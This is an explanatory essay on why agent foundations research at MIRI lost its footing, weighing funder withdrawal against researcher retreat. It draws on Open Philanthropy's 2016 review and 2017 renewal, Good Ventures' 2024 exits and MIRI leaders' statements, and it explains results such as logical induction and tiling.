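# Why agent foundations research lost funding: funder withdrawal or researcher retreat

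## Agent foundations, its backers and what is said to have declined

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, which tries to make powerful AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers use mathematics and conceptual argument to study how an idealised agent should reason when it cannot compute everything, how it should choose between actions, and when it can trust a successor it has built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, made this work its main focus in 2013 and disbanded its agent foundations team in June 2024. There are two competing explanations for what happened in between. The first is funder withdrawal, in which donors lost confidence in the work and reduced or refused money for it. The second is researcher retreat, in which the people who led the work lost hope in it and stopped doing it or seeking money for it.

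In the founding document, a MIRI research agenda titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could never justify confidence in a system smarter than its testers, because such a system might find strategies nobody had thought to test for. Designers would also need a formal account of what problem the system solves and why it should be expected to solve it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine could run that search in full, but practical chess programs rest on its concepts, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. The agenda got the name "agent foundations" in July 2016, when MIRI retitled it to tell it apart from a second agenda about machine learning, according to an update to MIRI's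 *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

### Two of its problems

Logical uncertainty is the problem of what probability to give a mathematical statement whose truth one cannot yet compute. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a sealed box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball down one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent a reasoner who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not one who knows every gear and still can't work out where the ball will land. This is because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

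*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 to show why that assumption is awkward. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then in the logician's sense every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. A sensible reasoner would start at about 10% and revise as it computed.

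Logical induction, the best-known result in agent foundations, assigns such probabilities by analogy with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one by one, which settles some of the bets. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy that a computer can generate efficiently (in polynomial time) can earn unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

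This forces sensible beliefs. Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for ever larger n. A trader could sell one share, wait for the digit, and sell another. It would collect 50 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of about 40 cents a share, without end. The criterion rules out such unlimited gains, so the reasoner's price has to settle near 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to predict distant digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, and that doing so guarantees many other good properties, including consistency in the limit and trust in one's own later beliefs. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledged that it wastes computing resources, makes no decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long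 run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

The other problem, tiling, concerns trust. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of an agent's properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. It defines one agent as trusting another when the first would not prefer to modify the second if given the chance. Tiling matters for safety because a safeguard does little good if the system that has it would rather remove it.

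The difficulty is that an agent cannot check everything a cleverer successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be cleverer. It has to argue in general terms, something like "my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so whatever it proves is true". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, blocks exactly this step for agents that rely on formal proof. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is

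□(□P → P) → □P

If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. So an agent that accepted in general that its own kind of proof is always right could prove every statement, including false ones. Agents that trust their future selves without grounds don't do much better. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such agents tend to avoid contradiction but may put a task off forever, since there will always be a later self to do it.

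Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues used this to sketch first positive results. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because any policy that includes rewriting has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes everything, so no agent has to trust another that it can't predict. Their second theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time, but it needs what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's separate choices already fit together well. They write that tiling theorems are still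 far from giving significant practical advice.

It is hard for an outsider to judge the value of results like these. Logical induction is a real advance on a question that goes back at least to 1950, but it doesn't give engineers anything to build. Whether it deserves funding depends on whether such conceptual progress will become useful before powerful AI arrives, and both donors and researchers could change their minds about that.

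### MIRI's changes of course, and who paid

MIRI's focus went through four periods.

- From 2013, agent foundations was the main focus. In July 2016, in *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that about half its research time would go to the new machine-learning agenda and half would stay with the old one.
- In 2017–2020 the main focus was a programme MIRI called its new research directions, which was engineering-heavy and mostly unpublished. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained the decision to share less by default and invited software engineers to apply.
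- In 2021–2022 MIRI regrouped. It looked for more promising plans and supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale.
- From 2023 its priorities were policy and communications, with research behind them.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that a project he had been most excited about, the unpublished work begun in 2017, had "largely failed". Agent foundations was a separate line of research, and MIRI's researchers were still publishing in it that year. The same update singles out Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling the boundary between an agent and its environment, as some of MIRI's most interesting public work. The end of agent foundations came more than three years after the update.

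The money came from a few sources. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It began as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a small number of large donors. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants, many to individual researchers. MIRI also drew on individual supporters, including Blake Borgeson, who gave $300,000 in a single donation (MIRI 2016).

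### What "decline" can mean

Fewer dollars is the most literal sense of the word. If donors spent less on agent foundations in 2024 than in 2019, funding fell.

A line of research can receive a smaller share of its field's funding without losing any money. If spending on AI safety grew fivefold while agent foundations received the same sum every year, its share would fall by four-fifths, even if no donor thought any less of it. People who remember when agent foundations was a large part of a tiny field may well experience this as a collapse.

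The work can also decline by losing its institutional home, and nobody disputes that this happened. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Its leaders had considered keeping the team as a separate group under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a group without its own legal entity, but decided against it. An independent researcher may find a grant and keep working, so funding need not fall, but he no longer has colleagues on the same payroll, a manager who raises the money, or a place for newcomers to apply.

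Grant databases are evidence of how many dollars agent foundations received and, if one also counts the same funders' other grants, of its share of their spending. MIRI's accounts give income and spending for the whole organisation, so they are a poor measure of what agent foundations received but a good measure of whether MIRI could have afforded to keep it. Financial records don't show whether the field lost its institutional home. The evidence for that is what MIRI announced, who now pays the people who left, and whether anyone built a replacement.

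### What each explanation predicts

If funders withdrew, their cuts or refusals should come before MIRI scaled the work back. MIRI should have been short of money at the time, with little in reserve, and researchers who kept applying after 2024 should mostly have been turned down. If researchers retreated, MIRI should have scaled the work back before any fall in grants, while it still had money in the bank, and those who still want to do agent foundations should be able to find funding.

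Whether the funder or the researchers pulled back first depends on which cutback is meant, because the work shrank more than once. MIRI halved its planned research time on agent foundations in 2016, moved its main focus elsewhere in 2017, and let the team go in 2024. Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to make a smaller grant than it had considered came before the 2017 change and almost eight years before the 2024 one. It didn't clearly come before the 2016 cut, because Open Philanthropy already mentioned MIRI's machine-learning agenda, announced that May, when it explained the grant.

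These predictions are also not conclusive. Researchers who expect a refusal may never apply, and the donors' withdrawal then looks from outside like researchers losing interest. Conversely, donors who hear a programme's founders doubt it have a reason to refuse funding to the people who continue the work. An organisation's finances and the fate of later applicants seem to be better tests only when read together. If the organisation had ample money when it closed a team, lack of money was not the reason, but it remains unclear whether any donor would have funded that team specifically.

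"Researcher" also covers both the sponsors of MIRI's agent foundations team and the team's members. By MIRI's account, the sponsors were Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and later grew pessimistic about it. Not all of the team's members agreed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written a little over a month after he lost his job, Demski (2024) said that he mainly expected to continue with agent foundations and had been applying for grants. If there was a retreat, it was by the people who controlled the budget, and to someone in Demski's position it would have felt much like a funder pulling out.

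### What the public record leaves out

Grant databases list awards but not applications, refusals, or the sums people asked for. A year with no grants for agent foundations could therefore mean that funders turned everyone down or that nobody applied, and the two explanations differ on which happened. Open Philanthropy's 2016 page is a rare exception, disclosing that the funder considered $1.5 million a year for two years and chose to give $500,000 instead. Otherwise the evidence about applications comes from applicants, as in Demski's post. In a comment under *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024), someone involved in a new group called AFFINE wrote that it had applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only a relatively small amount. A database could confirm the award but not how far it fell short of the request. Applicants whose grants came through quietly have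 less reason to post, so they are underrepresented in accounts like these.

Records of general support grants also don't show which research the funder paid for, because MIRI could spend the money on anything it did. The 2016 grant already covered two agendas. In 2020 MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from SFF. Its largest focus that year was the new research directions, and agent foundations was one of many smaller programmes. Publication counts don't help to divide the sum, because most of the work was confidential and MIRI warned that its public output was unrepresentative. Large grants to MIRI in those years are therefore weak evidence that funders believed in agent foundations, and a later fall in those grants would be equally weak evidence that they had stopped believing in it.

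## The view that funders lost confidence

The case for funder withdrawal begins in 2016, when Open Philanthropy put five pieces of MIRI's agent foundations work through a long review, was unpersuaded, and gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered. It published its reasons, where other donors could read them. Agent foundations had no product to sell and little support in universities, so it could not last long without donors who believed in it. On this view, MIRI's later moves away from the work are unsurprising, because the field's largest funder had told it that its main research had little potential.

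### The 2016 review

MIRI chose the five papers and results from its output of the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth dealt with whether a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers of the papers. No outside reviewer saw the fifth item, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours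 trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. At the end, the advisers and grant-makers met for a day to compare impressions.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, listed different questions for the outside reviewers and the advisers in an email. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints it. The outside reviewers were to judge the argument, the novelty, the difficulty and the significance for understanding reasoning in general. The advisers were to say how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and how much the risk from AI would fall if more work of this kind were done.

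Most reviewers in both groups thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would produce substantially more. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support.

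The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. Some thought it could help but that progress would be hard. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten of those years have now passed, and deep learning's progress has made that judgement matter more to both researchers and funders.

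Open Philanthropy was less certain than these findings suggest, and called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand the problem better. That is uncomfortable for a funder relying on expert opinion, although Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, and collaborators may share blind spots.

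Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but settled on $500,000, though it thought any figure from zero to the full amount was defensible. The larger grant would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers, at a time when its budget was about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything were mostly unrelated to the papers: MIRI had been early in describing the problem of giving AI the right goals, it had inspired other useful people, its new machine-learning agenda might turn out better, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted a hedge in case the research proved more valuable than it looked, since few others would pay for it.

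Open Philanthropy had never had much confidence in agent foundations, so "lost confidence" does not quite describe what happened in 2016. That year, Open Philanthropy declined to pay for growth. Four to six more researchers would have been a large addition to a small field, and their absence could have mattered for years, but the decision did not take money away from anyone already doing the work.

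Open Philanthropy set stricter terms for future funding. It expected to renew the grant after a year, then reassess in more depth after two. At that point it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some new kind of positive impact. MIRI could therefore have met these conditions without doing any more agent foundations research, which gave it a financial reason to put its effort elsewhere. There is no direct evidence that it shifted its effort for that reason, and the machine-learning agenda was older than the grant.

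Smaller donors also gave less than expected that year. With four days left in its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which it estimated was roughly 35–60% of what it would have expected based on past fundraisers. MIRI's staff saw many possible explanations, but worried in particular that donors now expected Open Philanthropy to cover the budget. Donors who took the review as a warning would also have given less, so the total doesn't show why donations fell short.

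### MIRI's reply

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Before any reviews came in, Soares made numerical forecasts for the outside reviewers, which are shown below next to the results as Open Philanthropy described them.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Reported reaction |
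|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

His prediction was least accurate for the last paper, about proof-checking software that can reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. He predicted the other reviews well, even in some details. For example, he expected complaints that the online-learning paper ignored standard simplifications, and a reviewer asked why MIRI's researchers hadn't taken the standard approach.

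If the outside reviewers were going to be unimpressed either way, their reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. This argument works less well for the advisers. Soares gave a 45% chance that they would call "Inductive Coherence" good progress by MIRI's own standards, and a 50% chance for the proof-checking paper. By his estimates they could easily have been impressed, so their judgment that progress was limited is some evidence about the work's quality.

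The choice of papers may have hurt MIRI too. "Inductive Coherence" describes how to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never sum to more than 1. The online-learning paper describes how to learn from patterns, such as the frequencies of digits in pi. Soares agreed with a reviewer that neither was compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in them because the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible. Attempts to combine the methods' advantages led to logical induction. Soares had meant the pair to count as one result, with a separate paper on game theory completing the five. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than any in the table, but it was not in the final selection.

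Yudkowsky objected to judging the research by its difficulty. In an email written before the reviews, he argued that difficult mathematics was a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. He thought techniques that carried over to a real AI system would have simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would feel that anyone could have thought of them. If he was right, asking outsiders how hard the results were to get would penalise the best work. But a group that had found nothing could make the same argument, and a funder would have no way to tell the two cases apart.

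Soares conceded much of the technical criticism. One adviser thought that practical AI systems would reason with probabilities and rules of thumb, and so probably avoid the obstacles that Löb's theorem creates for formal proof. Soares agreed with most of this, since humans more or less manage to trust themselves. But he replied that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either, so it is worth knowing what makes some self-reference reliable. An outside reviewer complained that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that don't fit established methods, hoping that some deep problems are merely awkward to study with the usual tools.

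He thought the real disagreement was about two other things. He believed that aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI comes first more easily than they thought. This diagnosis seems right. If so, a review of five papers was unlikely to bring the two sides together, because neither disagreement was about the papers.

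### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, Dewey explained his own reasoning about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. He warned that colleagues disagreed with parts of his assessment and that some of it was very likely mistaken. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

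Dewey began by reconstructing the best argument he could for the work. On this argument, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people won't be able to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should first understand what they are doing. Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, mostly in the ways MIRI thought. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply the missing understanding.

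He put the chance that MIRI's research would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%. The research aimed at complete descriptions of good reasoning derived from axioms, and he knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to design or fix a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

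Dewey lowered his estimate to about 20% because the work had few supporters among AI researchers. MIRI's defenders could blame its isolation from academia and its unusual way of writing. Dewey took this explanation seriously, partly because it seemed true in one case. He believed that MIRI had significantly advanced philosophical decision theory and that few professional philosophers had noticed. But he didn't think it explained the reaction to the rest of the work. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and with some care, which he wouldn't have expected from people put off by style. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction.

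Those figures assumed that little other alignment research would happen. Dewey thought it was more promising to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He put the chance that other research was more promising at about 75%, and thought that if it succeeded, agent foundations would have little left to add. That lowered his final estimate to around a 10% chance that a mature version of the work would significantly help people build aligned AI.

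Dewey still thought a one-in-ten chance of significant help was worth some of Open Philanthropy's money, especially since other funders were likely to neglect the work. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the research was more important than it looked, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. In the thread *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a commenter quoted a similar argument that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring, so a funder who wanted to cover the reasonable possibilities should include it.

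Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent but adjusted it. He expected that most serious flaws would lead to a system that didn't work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but didn't know how to fix, rather than to a catastrophe. He was worried about small early choices that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a null character, which still causes security holes. He also pointed out that probability theory helps engineers justify and understand machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in the same way.

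That last point is probably the best reply to Dewey's search for precedents, because it means a theory can be useful by giving engineers the right concepts, even if it doesn't describe a whole AI system from axioms. But it doesn't answer Dewey's comparison with other research. A funder could accept everything Soares said about basic theory and still think a dollar would do more good elsewhere.

### The 2017 renewal

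Later in 2017, sooner than it had planned, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. The annual amount of $1.25 million was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had turned down. It was intended to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

The main reason was a single review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, and both the field generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several more AI safety grants since then, and worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

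In 2017, MIRI moved its main focus away from agent foundations, and its largest institutional backer raised its support because of an agent foundations result. This counts against the view that funders withdrew. It was also the one result that outsiders had been unable to review the year before, which suggests that the 2016 verdict depended partly on timing.

Still, the renewal is weak evidence of confidence in the programme. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but that the case for MIRI's research having a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable had become more robust. The grant was general support, and MIRI expected to spend it on engineers and support staff as well as researchers. A funder that supports unlikely but potentially valuable research for these reasons can later stop because it has found better uses for the money,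 without thinking any worse of the research. Funding for agent foundations could therefore have fallen without any loss of confidence.

### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

In June 2024, the month MIRI let its agent foundations team go, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name. Together they made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it was not closing any whole programme, that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

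A commenter on Berger (2024), *Linkpost: An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named the areas Good Ventures was leaving. The list included wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds (whether AI systems could have moral status) and gene editing, and the commenter added that there were probably others outside animal welfare. Agent foundations was not on the list. Nothing in the announcement or the list connects the exits to MIRI's team or any other group doing agent foundations, although the dates are close.

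The reasons for the exits may matter more to the field than the exits themselves. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, wrote in the discussion that each area took up his attention and political influence and caused him stress, in addition to costing money. He had cut areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He also wanted distance from the rationality community, which centers on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded and where much agent foundations work first appears. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed good for the world on balance.

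Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, was the sharpest critic in that discussion. He said Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety. He thought Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods and associations, and that "sub-causes" was a poor name for what it had dropped. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to make broad cuts. Habryka listed MIRI and decision theory research among the things Open Philanthropy had once supported to great effect, but he didn't say that either had lost a grant in 2024.

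Elsewhere Habryka went further and named MIRI, Garrabrant and Demski among those who, as far as he could tell, could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they thought most important. He blamed the funder's fear of controversy but labelled the whole account speculative. Someone replying to him gave a more mundane explanation, that Open Philanthropy had only two people making grants for technical AI safety and funded few technical groups of any sort.

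If Habryka is right, funders did withdraw from people who do agent foundations, but for a reason that has little to do with the mathematics. In that case, neither a better theorem nor another glowing review like the one that secured the 2017 renewal would have helped. This explanation differs from the one that begins with the 2016 review, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

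Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy and was once MIRI's executive director, responded to criticism of this kind around the end of 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Most of the exchange was about politics, especially whether Open Philanthropy would support groups on the American right. He acknowledged that Good Ventures would not fund some of that work and said that Open Philanthropy recommended such grants to other donors instead. A refusal by Good Ventures therefore no longer necessarily meant that Open Philanthropy's staff thought little of a project. He also said that staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend, and had never settled these disagreements by majority vote.

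lukeprog came closest to discussing theoretical work in a remark about the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded to do mathematical research on AI alignment. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded it before and would do so again, depending on factors such as how much more money it could use. The center's research differs from agent foundations and is more closely tied to how neural networks work, but the remark suggests that Open Philanthropy had no general objection to theory.

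None of these statements, from the 2016 review to Muehlhauser's posts, included a funder saying that it had stopped funding agent foundations. But funders can withdraw without saying so. In the discussion under Berger's post, Habryka recalled that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged his work on SFF and another grant programme. He said he had gathered this mostly from casual conversations with its staff and people close to them.

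## The view that the researchers gave up on the work

MIRI's leaders said they had lost hope in agent foundations, while no donor announced that it had stopped funding the work. The case for researcher retreat rests mostly on what those leaders wrote between December 2020 and the end of 2024. Their statements are fairly credible, because an organisation that depends on donations has little to gain from telling donors that its research failed. But they are easy to misread, because the best known of them is about a different programme.

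### What failed in 2020

Engineers build today's leading AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. This produces systems that work but whose reasoning nobody designed. With its new research directions, MIRI tried to find another way to build powerful AI, on foundations that would make it easier to align. In its year-end update, MIRI (2020) published a statement from Soares that this project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort.

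Soares was unsure why the project had failed. He thought the cause might be mistakes in carrying it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory. They stopped partly because progress was slow. Soares argued that alignment researchers have to finish before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, so they should drop a project that is moving too slowly and look for one that could finish in time. This argument doesn't require the project to be misguided, so it could apply equally well to agent foundations, and MIRI's leaders applied it there in 2024.

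MIRI's researchers were still working on agent foundations in 2020, although some readers took the update to mean that MIRI was abandoning it. A MIRI employee corrected them in an online discussion, writing that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 programme but still pursuing the projects linked to agent foundations. The reader who had started the discussion replied that by "agent foundations" they had meant any research towards a basic understanding of agency. In that broad sense, MIRI had given up on the approach it liked best, but work continued on the original problems, such as logical uncertainty and trust between agents.

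MIRI's publications that year support the employee. MIRI singled out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses about the world may all be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant added several parts to *Embedded Agency*, and Demski reported what he considered a fairly large result in decision theory. MIRI's leaders were also considering supporting a wider range of approaches, which would have suited the agent foundations team. The December 2020 statement is therefore poor evidence of a retreat from agent foundations, though it does show that Soares and Yudkowsky were willing to drop a programme they had favoured once it seemed too slow.

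### The team stays but doesn't grow

MIRI later described the next two years as a contraction. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had not needed to raise money for some time, partly because of its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021–2022, but it did not say which research it had scaled back. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, MIRI (2024) said it had given "smaller-scale support" to both agent foundations and the 2017 programme. It added in a footnote that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size and that MIRI had made no effort to expand it.

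So the 2017 programme, which had been MIRI's largest focus and had already lost staff by the end of 2020, probably accounted for most of the contraction. It is less clear what "smaller-scale" meant for a team that kept all its members. The leaders may have given the team less of their time, or MIRI may only have meant that the team was small compared with the main effort of earlier years.

The dates are also uncertain. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, gave his own view of past projects in a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser. He recalled an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 that involved many people and produced essentially nothing, though he thought it was the right bet. He may have meant an attempt to rescue the 2017 programme after Soares's statement, or he may have been dating the programme itself loosely. Either way, he listed it separately from the agent foundations team,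 which he called "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research that shaped how others discuss agency.

Like Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016, MIRI's treatment of the team in these years kept agent foundations going without paying for it to grow. A field this small depends on newcomers, and for two years its main employer didn't try to recruit any. That may have mattered more than one would guess from the unchanged headcount.

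### Pessimism without closure

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's public writing became much more pessimistic. "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim," he wrote in late 2021. He saw no way out through hard work alone, but thought people could hope that some part of his understanding was wrong and prepare for that possibility. In 2022 he published an essay listing the reasons he expected AGI to be lethal, and a mock announcement that MIRI's strategy was now to die with dignity.

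He criticized nearly everyone. Summarizing its writing from this period, MIRI said that most alignment researchers were either working on side issues or assuming away the central difficulties, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed. Agent foundations was part of that failure, but MIRI didn't single it out. MIRI also warned in the summary that giving up would be a mistake.

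When Soares handed the leadership of MIRI to Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, in 2023, Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths (MIRI, 2023). Bourgon thought that so much open despair from both the chief executive and the founder had been hard on MIRI, and he expected to be better at rallying the staff.

Yet the agent foundations team survived these years. Around this time, a MIRI employee who was asked about the organisation's plans gave a personal account of its two standards for research. MIRI would make sure that any idea with even a "tiny scrap of hope" got money, at MIRI or elsewhere, unless other funders were already giving it as much as it could use. It would put everything it had into an idea with significant hope. Nothing then met the higher standard, but the research that MIRI's own staff had chosen to pursue met the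 lower one, and the employee said that MIRI was as good a place as any to host it.

Pessimism about alignment was therefore not enough reason to close the team. On this account, an organisation that expected almost every approach to fail had a reason to keep many small projects going, since any of them might succeed. Between then and June 2024, either MIRI's leaders lost even the little hope in agent foundations that this required, or MIRI began to require more. Its public statements suggest some of both.

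### The turn to policy

In the January 2024 update, Bourgon explained why MIRI had made policy and communications its priorities. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which made it seem more plausible that companies could build dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

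MIRI concluded that it should try to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, despite the slow technical progress. MIRI's leaders therefore moved away from research partly because the prospects for an agreement had improved, which the phrase "giving up" leaves out.

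MIRI's expected date for AGI seems to have changed little. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, or about 2032. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, recalled that by 2016–2017 various people there already expected it between 2030 and 2040, and that their estimates had not changed much since. If he is right, ChatGPT did not suddenly convince MIRI's leaders that time was short. About seven of the available years had passed, and agent foundations still had no result that engineers could use. That would have been a reason to lose hope even if the chatbots had been less impressive.

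Soares and Yudkowsky also had a more radical reason. According to another footnote, both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Someone who holds this view would not want to expand the agent foundations team even if AGI were fifty years away.

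The update also contains a dissent headed only "Lisa comments", almost certainly written by Lisa Thiergart. MIRI had hired her as research manager in 2023, and Bourgon thanked her for her thoughts on the post. She agreed that pushing for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength and should remain a substantial focus. She thought regulators and AI companies were short of rigorous technical arguments, and that MIRI was perhaps uniquely able to supply some of them.

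In her dissent, Thiergart asked for more staff doing experiments and for work that would support safety standards, rather than defending the agent foundations team. She mentioned agent foundations as experience to draw on when writing theoretical frameworks for regulators. If she had won the argument, MIRI would have kept more researchers, but probably not for the problems that Garrabrant and Demski were working on.

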